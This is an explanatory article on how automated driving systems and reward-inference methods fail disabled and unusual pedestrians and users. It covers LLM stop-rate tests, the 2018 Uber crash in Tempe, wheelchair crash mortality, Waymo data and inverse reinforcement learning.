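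| Model | Median stop rate across all groups | Results for disability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed"; "nonspeaking" and "ADHD" also among the lowest |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed"; 99.6% to 100% for every other label |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | Lower for several disability labels |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | Lower for "paralysed", but few significant differences between groups in general |

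If Qwen-3 stops 10% of the time, it would fail to stop in about 2,840 of the 3,157 scenes, all of which show someone about to cross. Even Llama-3.1, at 95%, would fail to stop in roughly 160, compared with at most 13 for any other disability label.

Adding a sentence can change a model's answer, so the fairest comparison is between two labels rather than between a label and the original text. For example, Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of scenes when the description gave no gender but in 61% when it said the pedestrian was female. Comparing labels still shows a clear effect for disability, because "nondisabled" and "able-bodied" also added words and had some of Qwen-3's highest stop rates.

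It is unclear why "paralysed" had such low rates. The models may treat paralysis as an inability to move and predict that the person will not enter the road, even though the description shows them trying to. That prediction would be a mistake rather than hostility, since many paralysed people cross streets in wheelchairs, but the car would fail to stop either way. This explanation would not account for Qwen-3's low rates for "nonspeaking" and "ADHD", which have no obvious connection to whether someone can cross.

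The results are better evidence about these models' associations than about danger on the road. A camera can't show that a person is paralysed, and an automatic description would more likely mention a wheelchair. Still, such descriptions do include unrequested labels, as when the model that described the scenes mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times.

Three of the four language models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Yoldas and colleagues chose small models partly because large ones are hard to run on board a car. The fourth, GPT-4o, is much larger and varied less between groups, but it dates from 2024, and one model isn't enough evidence that size or newer training solves the problem. The team also took each model's most probable immediate answer and left step-by-step reasoning for later work. The figures therefore shouldn't be applied to the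 much stronger models of late 2026 without a new test.

For models that take images, the team could not change a pedestrian's traits while keeping the rest of the picture the same, so they asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for a safe crossing. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it separately whether the car should stop and which traits the pedestrian seemed to have. A consistent model would always stop in these scenes. The median stop rates ranged from 30% for Qwen-3-VL to 1% for LLaVA-NeXT, so these models were unfit for the task regardless of who was crossing.

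The differences between groups in this second test are harder to interpret. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and none of those it classified as dark-skinned, which resembles the human bias. But another model, SPHINX, showed the opposite pattern, stopping for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. The pictures of different groups also differ in traffic, distance and light, and the test drops any scene in which a model fails to recognize that someone wants to cross. If that happens more often for one group, the comparison leaves out the worst failures. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that this test is less robust than the text-based one. The two tests show that models can treat pedestrians unequally, but they don't show that the models learned to do so from human drivers.

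Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering out information about pedestrians' traits, because the models tended to stop more often without it. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model to describe a pedestrian, including signs of age, and a language model to predict whether the person will yield to the car. In simulation, the system wrongly predicted that 3 of 40 children and 3 of 40 older people would yield, compared with 1 of 40 adults. On 24 real cases from PIE, its predictions were correct for 6 of 8 children, 7 of 8 older people and all 8 adults. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

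A larger gap appeared in how close the simulated car came to hitting someone. When it braked at the same distances for everyone, it came within two seconds of a collision with 10 of 60 children, 11 of 60 older people and 2 of 60 adults. When it used estimated age to brake earlier for children and older people, those numbers fell to 4 and 5. A filter that removed age would have prevented this adjustment. But the simulated children and older people moved according to the simulator's standard rules, and Pu and colleagues did not test the widest braking margin on adults. Braking earlier for everyone might have worked as well without requiring the car to guess anyone's age, though it would have caused some delay.

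## Who is injured and who is held responsible

Few errors of the kinds described so far injure anyone, but one fatal case is unusually well documented. On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, published a *Vehicle Automation Report* that reconstructs what the software did and a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that analyzes the causes.

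### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m., the car was driving itself in the right lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
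| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car's sensors detected her in time, but the software failed in how it used labels to predict movement. It gave each object a goal typical of its class, then considered the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of traveling along that lane. The software gave objects labeled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

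Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but the system discarded the record of her movement each time it gave her a new label. Even when a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the system still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. Based on the lane widths NTSB gives, she covered about 9 meters in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 meters per second. A forecast that extended this motion would have put her in front of the car.

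The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although it could still forecast a crossing from their observed speed if it continuously labeled them as pedestrians. It never labeled Herzberg as one. In one passage, NTSB attributes the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk too, but its later analysis treats the wrong label and the missing goal as separate faults. The later analysis is more convincing because NTSB explains there that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for jaywalking.

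Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing midblock, and the company had trained them to expect jaywalkers. More footage of people walking with bicycles might have made the software's label more consistent, but it would not have changed the crosswalk rule or the rule that discarded the tracking history, both of which developers had designed.

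The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within the limits Uber had set. Those limits capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s² each second. Under them, stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 meters, and the car was that far from Herzberg roughly 2.3 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted that she would cross when it first labeled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have had just enough room to stop.

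Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. When the pause ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

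The Volvo had its own automatic braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British test center, Thatcham Research, got a similar result with a real car and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle.

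After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, removed the one-second pause, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that in a simulation the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result comes from Uber, and its engineers already knew the case. Still, keeping the history should help with other people whom a system can't classify, because the system can use their motion even when the label is wrong.

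### Who answered for the death

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. In the last 6 seconds, she did not look up until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

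Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car.

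The NTSB's findings give that argument considerable support. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. This gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice if she stopped watching. The company could review video of its operators but rarely did. The NTSB described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

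Uber faced no criminal charges. The county attorney's office that would normally have decided had worked with the company before, so it passed the case to the attorney of neighboring Yavapai County. Polk (2019), a short letter, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case for a decision about other charges. The letter gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the evidence or the law prevented charges against the company. Arizona's governor had already suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company had stopped all its tests on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

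Regulators had required little of companies testing automated cars. Arizona required no application if the car had a person inside. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, let companies choose whether to submit safety assessments of their own systems. NTSB counted Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor and recommended that both governments make safety submissions mandatory and evaluate them. NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

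NTSB also listed Herzberg's conduct among the contributing factors. She had crossed illegally in front of an approaching car, and the methamphetamine in her blood had possibly impaired her perception and judgment. This may explain why she didn't get out of the way, but it does not excuse a design that did not account for people like her. An earlier NTSB review of 15 pedestrian crashes found that alcohol or other drugs had impaired the pedestrian's decisions in six. In response to the crash, the city of Tempe added signs telling pedestrians not to cross and replaced a decorative brick path on the median, which looked like a walkway, with rocks that are hard to walk on.

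### From errors to injuries

The crash depended on several things going wrong together. A simple product separates them:

expected harm = exposure × chance of error × chance that an error causes injury × severity

Exposure is how often a person meets an automated car in a situation where an error could matter. The other terms describe what happens at such a meeting. In this invented example, the car makes errors equally often for two people, but one is less able to get out of its way and more likely to suffer a serious injury:

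| | Meetings per year | Chance of error | Chance that an error injures | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking adult | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 | 0.002 |
| Wheelchair user | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 1.5 | 0.006 |

An audit of errors would find no disparity here, although the wheelchair user's expected harm is three times the other person's. Expected harm can also hide a disparity. If the wheelchair user went out only a third as often, both people would have an expected harm of 0.002, and injury statistics would not show that each trip was three times as dangerous for the wheelchair user.

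The main evidence on actual deaths comes from crashes with human drivers. Kraemer and Benton (2015), in *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA*, estimated how many wheelchair users died as pedestrians from 2006 to 2012. They compared two incomplete lists, one of 185 deaths that a federal database coded as involving a wheelchair and one of 107 deaths from newspaper reports. Thirty-seven deaths were on both lists, so newspapers had reported 20% of the deaths on the federal list. If they reported 20% of all such deaths, their 107 cases imply a total of about 535. A correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 528.

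That amounts to 2.07 deaths per 100,000 wheelchair users per year, 36% higher than the general population's rate of 1.52. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.60 to 2.54, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a death more likely to be on the other. If conspicuous crashes tend to get both a newspaper story and a careful police report, the true number of deaths is higher than estimated. Kraemer and Benton also left out news stories about people on "scooters", because they could not always tell a mobility scooter from a moped.

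BMJ's *US pedestrian wheelchair users third more likely to die in car crashes* (2015), the publisher's own summary, uses this average as its headline. But the comparison does not adjust for age. More than half of the wheelchair users in the study were 65 or older, and older pedestrians in general are more likely to die. The paper's estimates for wheelchair users aged 30 and over add up to 528 deaths. If these people had died at the usual rates for their ages, there would have been roughly 510. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to reflect age.

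A disparity remains among men. The same calculation predicts 289 deaths among men aged 30 and over who used wheelchairs, but an estimated 416 died, 44% more. Men aged 50 to 64 who used wheelchairs had a death rate 75% above that of other men their age. Women who used wheelchairs died at a slightly lower rate than women in general (0.73 against 0.91), though that difference could be due to chance.

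The study can't show which factor raises the death rate, because it measures deaths per year lived rather than per street crossed. If wheelchair users cross fewer streets than other people, each crossing is more dangerous for them than the death rates suggest. Kraemer and Benton found no record of the driver braking or swerving in 76% of the fatal crashes, and they note that drivers may find wheelchair users hard to see at night. They give no matching figure for other pedestrians, so this does not prove that drivers overlook wheelchair users more often.

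Wheelchair users also change their behavior to stay safe. In *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers*, Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026) cite research in which wheelchair users crossed only after drivers had stopped completely, and another study in which those who met automated vehicles checked whether the vehicles had recognized them as pedestrians. Others take long detours or avoid going out at night. Such caution may prevent injuries, but it takes time and limits their freedom, and crash statistics don't measure these effects.

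Better automated driving could prevent only some of the deaths among people who use motorized mobility aids. Boess and colleagues report that these users accounted for about 5% of Dutch traffic deaths from 2018 to 2022, and estimate very roughly that wheelchair users are 1% of people in traffic. More than half of the deaths involved nobody else, and about a third, or roughly 13 a year, came from crashes with other vehicles.

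### Can a disparity coexist with greater safety?

Automated cars could make more errors around some groups of people than others and still be safer than human drivers for every group. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas.

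If wheelchair users faced the same relative danger from Waymo's cars as from human drivers, their risk would fall by 93%, like everyone else's. They would be worse off only if their risk relative to other pedestrians were more than 14 times as high with Waymo as with human drivers (100 / 7 ≈ 14.3). The average gaps in the detector audits are much smaller. Li and colleagues, for example, found that detectors missed children more often than adults, but less than twice as often.

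Waymo calculated these figures itself. It raised the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that drivers don't report to the police, a national estimate that may not fit every city. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also points to a large benefit. The study covered about 50 million miles, and Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the gains may not carry over to other companies or places.

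The summary tables do not show whether the benefit reaches every group. Waymo breaks its results down by city and type of crash, with separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not by pedestrians' age or disability. Even if it did, seven crashes would be too few to compare groups. Suppose wheelchair users would be the victims in 1% of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers, or 0.93 crashes. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous to them as human drivers are, there would be a 39% chance (e^−0.93) of no such crash in 271 million miles. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 870 million miles.

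Outsiders can look into individual crashes because the release notes from Waymo (2025) list downloadable files that identify each crash by its number in the federal reporting system. A researcher could look up the seven pedestrian crashes and check whether the descriptions mention a child or a wheelchair. That would show how many were injured, but not how many children or wheelchair users the cars had encountered without hitting them.

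Records of human driving also often omit the victim's wheelchair. Kraemer and Benton found 104 of the newspapers' 107 deaths in the federal database, but only 37 of those, about a third, had a code for a wheelchair. An estimate based on those codes would greatly understate how dangerous human drivers are to wheelchair users, and would make an automated car look worse by comparison than it should.

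This is a reason to judge automated cars by more than how they compare with human drivers, though not a reason to keep human drivers where the cars are much safer. Wheelchair users could reasonably demand a cheap software change that would prevent most of their remaining injuries, even if their risk had already fallen. Uber's decision to discard tracking history would have been a poor one even if the car had been safer than most human drivers.

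### What the rules and tests cover

Official tests mostly simulate pedestrians of ordinary appearance. In 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians. As adopted, its track tests use dummies of an adult and a child on foot, so a braking system that works only for adults would fail. Because no dummy represents a wheelchair user, a car can pass without being able to recognize one.

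Testers could add more kinds of pedestrian. Thatcham Research's dummy with a bicycle shows that they can reproduce an unusual case once they know about it. Choosing the cases beforehand is harder. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of measures for evaluating how well automated vehicles detect people who move in different ways. In its online eye-tracking experiment with 1,272 participants, people looked less at wheelchair users than at other groups in scenes about automated vehicles. Most participants also endorsed fairness and diversity as values, which suggests that good intentions may not be enough, although where people look in a picture does not show what engineers will test.

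The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets this goal for the vehicles as a whole, not separately for each group of road users, so its effect on disabled pedestrians will depend on whether officials look at results for particular groups or accept a good average.

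In London, Uber and the British company Wayve received private hire licenses in August 2026, and Uber began offering rides in 15 automated vehicles that September (Giles, 2026, *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*). Each vehicle has a safety driver, the safeguard that failed in Tempe. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had not yet published its guidance for companies seeking the new permit for automated services.

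Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability and technology, told Giles that driverless cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. The article includes no test results for the London vehicles, so whether they make this mistake still needs to be investigated. The Tempe crash shows why it would matter, because Uber's old software predicted that a bicycle would travel along its lane. It could have made the same wrong forecast for a wheelchair user crossing the road if it mistook the wheelchair for a bicycle.

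Other campaigners were more worried about passengers. Many disabled people rely on taxi drivers to help them find the car, load luggage or set up a ramp, and Rensa Gaunt of the disability rights organization Inclusion London fears they will lose this help. But some drivers illegally refuse to carry guide dogs, and Gaunt says it is exciting to think of taxis without that risk. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, is less sure that a driverless taxi would accept the dog. Williams also objects that companies present automated cars as a solution for disabled people when the underlying problem is inaccessible public transport.

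## Inferring what an unusual person wants from what they do

A taxi driver who helps a passenger to the door has to judge what the passenger wants. Software that took over this task would have to estimate what the passenger wants too, often from their behavior. A reward is a number that represents how much someone wants an outcome, and researchers usually call inferring rewards from behavior "inverse reinforcement learning". Nobody can observe rewards, so the system needs a rule that connects them to actions, and that rule may be wrong for a particular person.

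### The usual rule

The most common rule is the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the simplified notation used here, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, write it as

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and r(c) is that option's reward to them. The exponential function exp turns each reward into a positive weight, and Σ sums the weights of all options c′ in the choice set, meaning everything the person could have chosen. The "rationality parameter" β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the option with the highest reward more consistently. The name is unfortunate because β can be low even when the person reasons well, for example if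 a touchscreen registers a trembling finger in the wrong place.

To infer rewards, the system applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of whichever sets of rewards make the observed choices likely.

With only two options, the formula reduces to a simple relation: the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals β times the difference in reward. Suppose a person picks A 70% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847, and the inferred difference depends on β:

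| | β | Difference in reward between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| What the system assumes | 3 | 0.847 / 3 = 0.28 |
| What is true of the person | 0.5 | 0.847 / 0.5 = 1.69 |

The system understates how much the person prefers A by a factor of six. Watching them for longer will not help, because both explanations predict the same 70%. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that, from passive observation, a biased user can look identical to an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards, and it argues for active intervention instead. Suppose the system adds a benefit worth 1 to option B. If β is 3 and the original difference was 0.28, the person will choose A only about 10% of the time. If β is 0.5 and the difference was 1.69, they will still choose A 59% of the time. This test works only if the system knows what the added benefit is worth to that person.

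A sixfold error is sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if β is the only thing a system gets wrong, it still ranks all possible courses of action correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the matching formula, in which the inferred rewards equal the true ones multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β. Here the inferred rewards are 0.5 / 3, or one sixth, of the true ones, and the system still correctly infers that the person prefers A.

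The error matters when the system weighs the preference against something else. If the drawbacks of fetching A instead of B amount to 1 on the same scale, a helper that infers a difference of 0.28 will not fetch A, although the person would gain 1.69. The same problem arises when a system balances one person's wishes against other people's.

Variation in β between a person's own choices also matters, because the result on rankings assumes a single β. Someone with a tremor might use both a touchscreen (β = 0.5) and voice commands (β = 3). They choose soup over salad 70% of the time by touch, and pasta over salad 80% of the time by voice. The true differences in value relative to salad are 1.69 for soup and 0.46 for pasta, so they like soup best. A system that uses β = 3 for both will infer 0.28 for soup and 0.46 for pasta, and will serve pasta.

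Developers normally use one fixed value of β for all feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots using people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The paper proposes changing β with the context, so that comparisons likely to reflect a cognitive bias count for less. Developers could also give less weight to comparisons made through a difficult interface, but this would make the system less sensitive to what those users say unless it also corrected the strength of their preferences.

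The values in the example are not extreme. To simulate a varied crowd, *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) draws β from 0.1 to 10 and adds occasional accidental errors and some short-sightedness. Most of the simulated users make mistakes in 15% to 40% of comparisons, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found among real people. Error rates this different require different values of β, although the numerical range of β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards.

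### Options the person does not have

A wheelchair user who cannot climb stairs enters a building by its ramp on ten visits. Suppose a system starts with two equally likely explanations: she is indifferent between stairs and ramps, or she prefers ramps by 1 unit. With β = 3, she would have a 95% chance of choosing the ramp on each visit if she preferred it and a 50% chance if she were indifferent. After ten visits, the odds in favor of the preference are about 630 to 1.

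The system went wrong by including the stairs among her options. If it had known that the ramp was her only way in, both explanations would have predicted the ramp with certainty, and the odds would have stayed even. Her behavior contains no information about whether she likes ramps. She may dislike them, but a route planner that has wrongly concluded she likes them could send her up a steep one when there is a level entrance around the corner.

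Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to estimate attentional biases from behavior, which could help in such cases.

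Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots on four 20-by-20 grids to find out which mistakes about a person's options do the most damage. The person wanted to reach a goal while avoiding lava squares and unnecessary steps. They took the best route available to them, and the robot inferred their rewards from it while assuming they had a different set of routes to choose from. The table shows the average regret, the amount of true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. In the table, "the best route" means the best of all the routes that the person had or the robot thought they had.

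| Was the best route open to the person? | Robot's mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added routes the person did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added routes the person did not have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. Harm and benefit cancel exactly in the first two rows because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns a harmful case into an equally helpful one. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7.

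In such a case, the person picks the less bad of two options, and the robot knows of better options but not of the worse one. Suppose a wheelchair user can take a long, bumpy path or an even longer, bumpier one, and she takes the first. The robot doesn't know about the longer path, but it does know about a short, smooth one with steps. It sees her choose what looks like the worst route and concludes that she enjoys long, bumpy rides. Disabled people may face this situation fairly often, since the obvious option can be closed to them and they may use workarounds that a designer has never considered. The simulations did not test how often this happens, because most of the choice sets were random.

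Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes the disastrous cases less likely. But this would not prevent the mistake about the stairs, where the system assumed an option the person didn't have. The paper also suggests having the system check its list of options with the user, which could reduce that risk.

A robot can more easily detect that its model is wrong when a person does something the model treats as impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default. For example, a car whose model had no category for a wheelchair rolling backward could slow down when it encountered one.

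### What the person believes about the controls

People also choose actions based on what they expect those actions to do, and their expectations can be wrong. Someone new to a powered wheelchair may expect it to stop the moment they release the joystick. If it rolls on a little, they will end up by the window each time they aim for their desk. A system that assumes they know how the chair behaves will infer that they want to be by the window.

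Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to correct for such beliefs. Their program starts with observations of a person doing tasks whose goals are known. It infers what the person must have believed about the controls for their actions to make sense, then uses those beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. One known task is not enough, because any action would make sense if the person believed it led straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules out this explanation.

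In simulated navigation, a standard method failed to learn the right rewards when it assumed the simulated person's beliefs were correct, but learned them accurately when it used estimates of those beliefs. Learning the beliefs and rewards together, without known goals, worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first and then learning the rewards.

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most found it hard and crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. It then replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions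 were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

This is good evidence that people's actions can reflect consistent mistaken beliefs instead of random error. But the human study tested whether the method could help people steer, not whether it could infer rewards, and the method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same. It might also give wrong results for someone with a tremor who fully understands how a joystick works but pushes it farther than intended. A model of mistaken beliefs might be able to reproduce the tremor's effect, but the paper does not test this.

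A developer may not notice this kind of error, because the model can still predict behavior well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that assumes the wrong beliefs will estimate the wrong rewards even if it fits the behavior perfectly. The system in the wheelchair example would correctly predict that the person will stop by the window, and would fail only after a technician adjusted the brakes. The paper also cites earlier work showing that some predictions about changed conditions remain reliable even when the rewards are uncertain.

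### How much harm a small error can do

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that in the worst case it does not, when actions are chosen from a continuous range, such as the angle of a joystick. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model's, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error of more than half the maximum possible.

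The construction is artificial. Suppose a system has seen a single joystick push, at exactly 40 degrees. The imaginary person behaves as the model expects, except that when they want to go left, they are enormously more likely than the model predicts to push at almost exactly 40 degrees. This range is so narrow that their overall behavior hardly differs from the model's predictions. But the one push in the data is strong evidence that they want to go left, and the system misses it. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a disability that would produce it.

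They also prove a more encouraging result. Under certain conditions,

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

The average is over the sets of actions that the person might have happened to produce. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the person's real behavior and the model's, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The constant c describes how sharply action probabilities change as the rewards change. If c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the squared error averages at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Because the limit applies to the squared error, halving the typical error requires cutting D to a quarter.

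The main condition is log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward of an option never makes someone who already prefers it switch to another. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition, and they warn that relying on the limit when the condition fails could lead to catastrophic errors.

The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. If the model is wrong about what the person believes, D is at most

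2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in beliefs) / (1 − γ)²

where γ is how much each further step into the future counts compared with the one before. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of just 0.01 in the assumed probabilities allows D to be as high as 10. That would be an enormous difference between two people choosing among five actions.

The experiments are more reassuring than this formula. In grids and in Lunar Lander, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the controls or were still learning. Small differences between the person and the model led to small errors in the inferred rewards. The team then recorded 10 real players, trained a program to imitate them, and tested a series of human models that ranged from a nearly perfect player to the imitation. The more closely the model resembled the real players,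 the more accurately the team could infer where they were trying to land. However, the imitation combined all 10 players, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for a player who flies very differently from the rest.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, show that a model that predicts behavior better can be worse at inferring goals. In their example, which has two goals and three actions, one model matches the observed frequency of every action exactly, but a less accurate model assigns a higher probability to the correct goals. This happens because both models treat the goals as equally common, when one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model has a second error that partly cancels the first. With the correct goal frequencies in both models, the more accurate one would infer the goals better.

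This does not contradict the limit proved by Hong and colleagues, because lowering the limit on the error does not guarantee that the error itself falls at every step. A developer who improves one part of a human model can temporarily make the inferred rewards worse, and would have to test the rewards directly to find out.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate take a stricter approach. They ask when a system with a wrong model and unlimited data would still learn rewards that lead to exactly the right decisions. In their answers for the Boltzmann-rational model, which follow, a policy is a plan that gives an action for every situation.

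| What the model gets wrong | Finds the best policies? | Ranks all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of the person's mistakes, if their best action is still their most frequent | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| How actions change the world | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| How much the person values the future | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The second row covers many kinds of unusual behavior, but not all. Suppose someone wants the top button on a panel but can rarely reach it and usually hits the one below. Their best action is not their most frequent one, so the system will infer that they prefer the lower button. It may be easier to infer what someone wants when they make many random mistakes than when they make the same mistake every time.

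The table also shows why the soup example went wrong. The system identified the better option within each pair, soup over salad and pasta over salad, as the second row guarantees. But that guarantee covers only the situations in which the system observed the person, and it had never observed a choice between soup and pasta. Skalse and Abate find that no standard model can guarantee the right decisions when the effects of actions change, even if it describes the person perfectly.

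A model that assumes people always choose the best option is even more fragile, since it tolerates no mismatch. However, Skalse and Abate count even a tiny change in the best policy as a failure. They expect slightly wrong assumptions about the future to lead to similar, though not identical, decisions, which fits the experiments by Hong and colleagues.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

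The results so far show what happens when an assumed human model is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot instead learn the model and the rewards together from behavior without further assumptions.

They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The system sees only the actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Adam, the man who pushes his wheelchair backward across intersections, shows how different the explanations can be:

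- He wants to cross the road and has found an efficient way to do it.
- He wants to stay on the sidewalk but is confused or drunk.
- He wants nothing, and simply moves this way whatever the result.
- He wants to avoid crossing, and always does the opposite of what would help.

More observation cannot determine what he wants, because the proof already assumes that the system knows what he would do in every situation. Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest (Occam's razor), but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Explanations in which the person wants nothing, or wants exactly whatever they do, are among the shortest. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so choosing the simplest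 explanation cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture, but the result about opposites does not depend on it.

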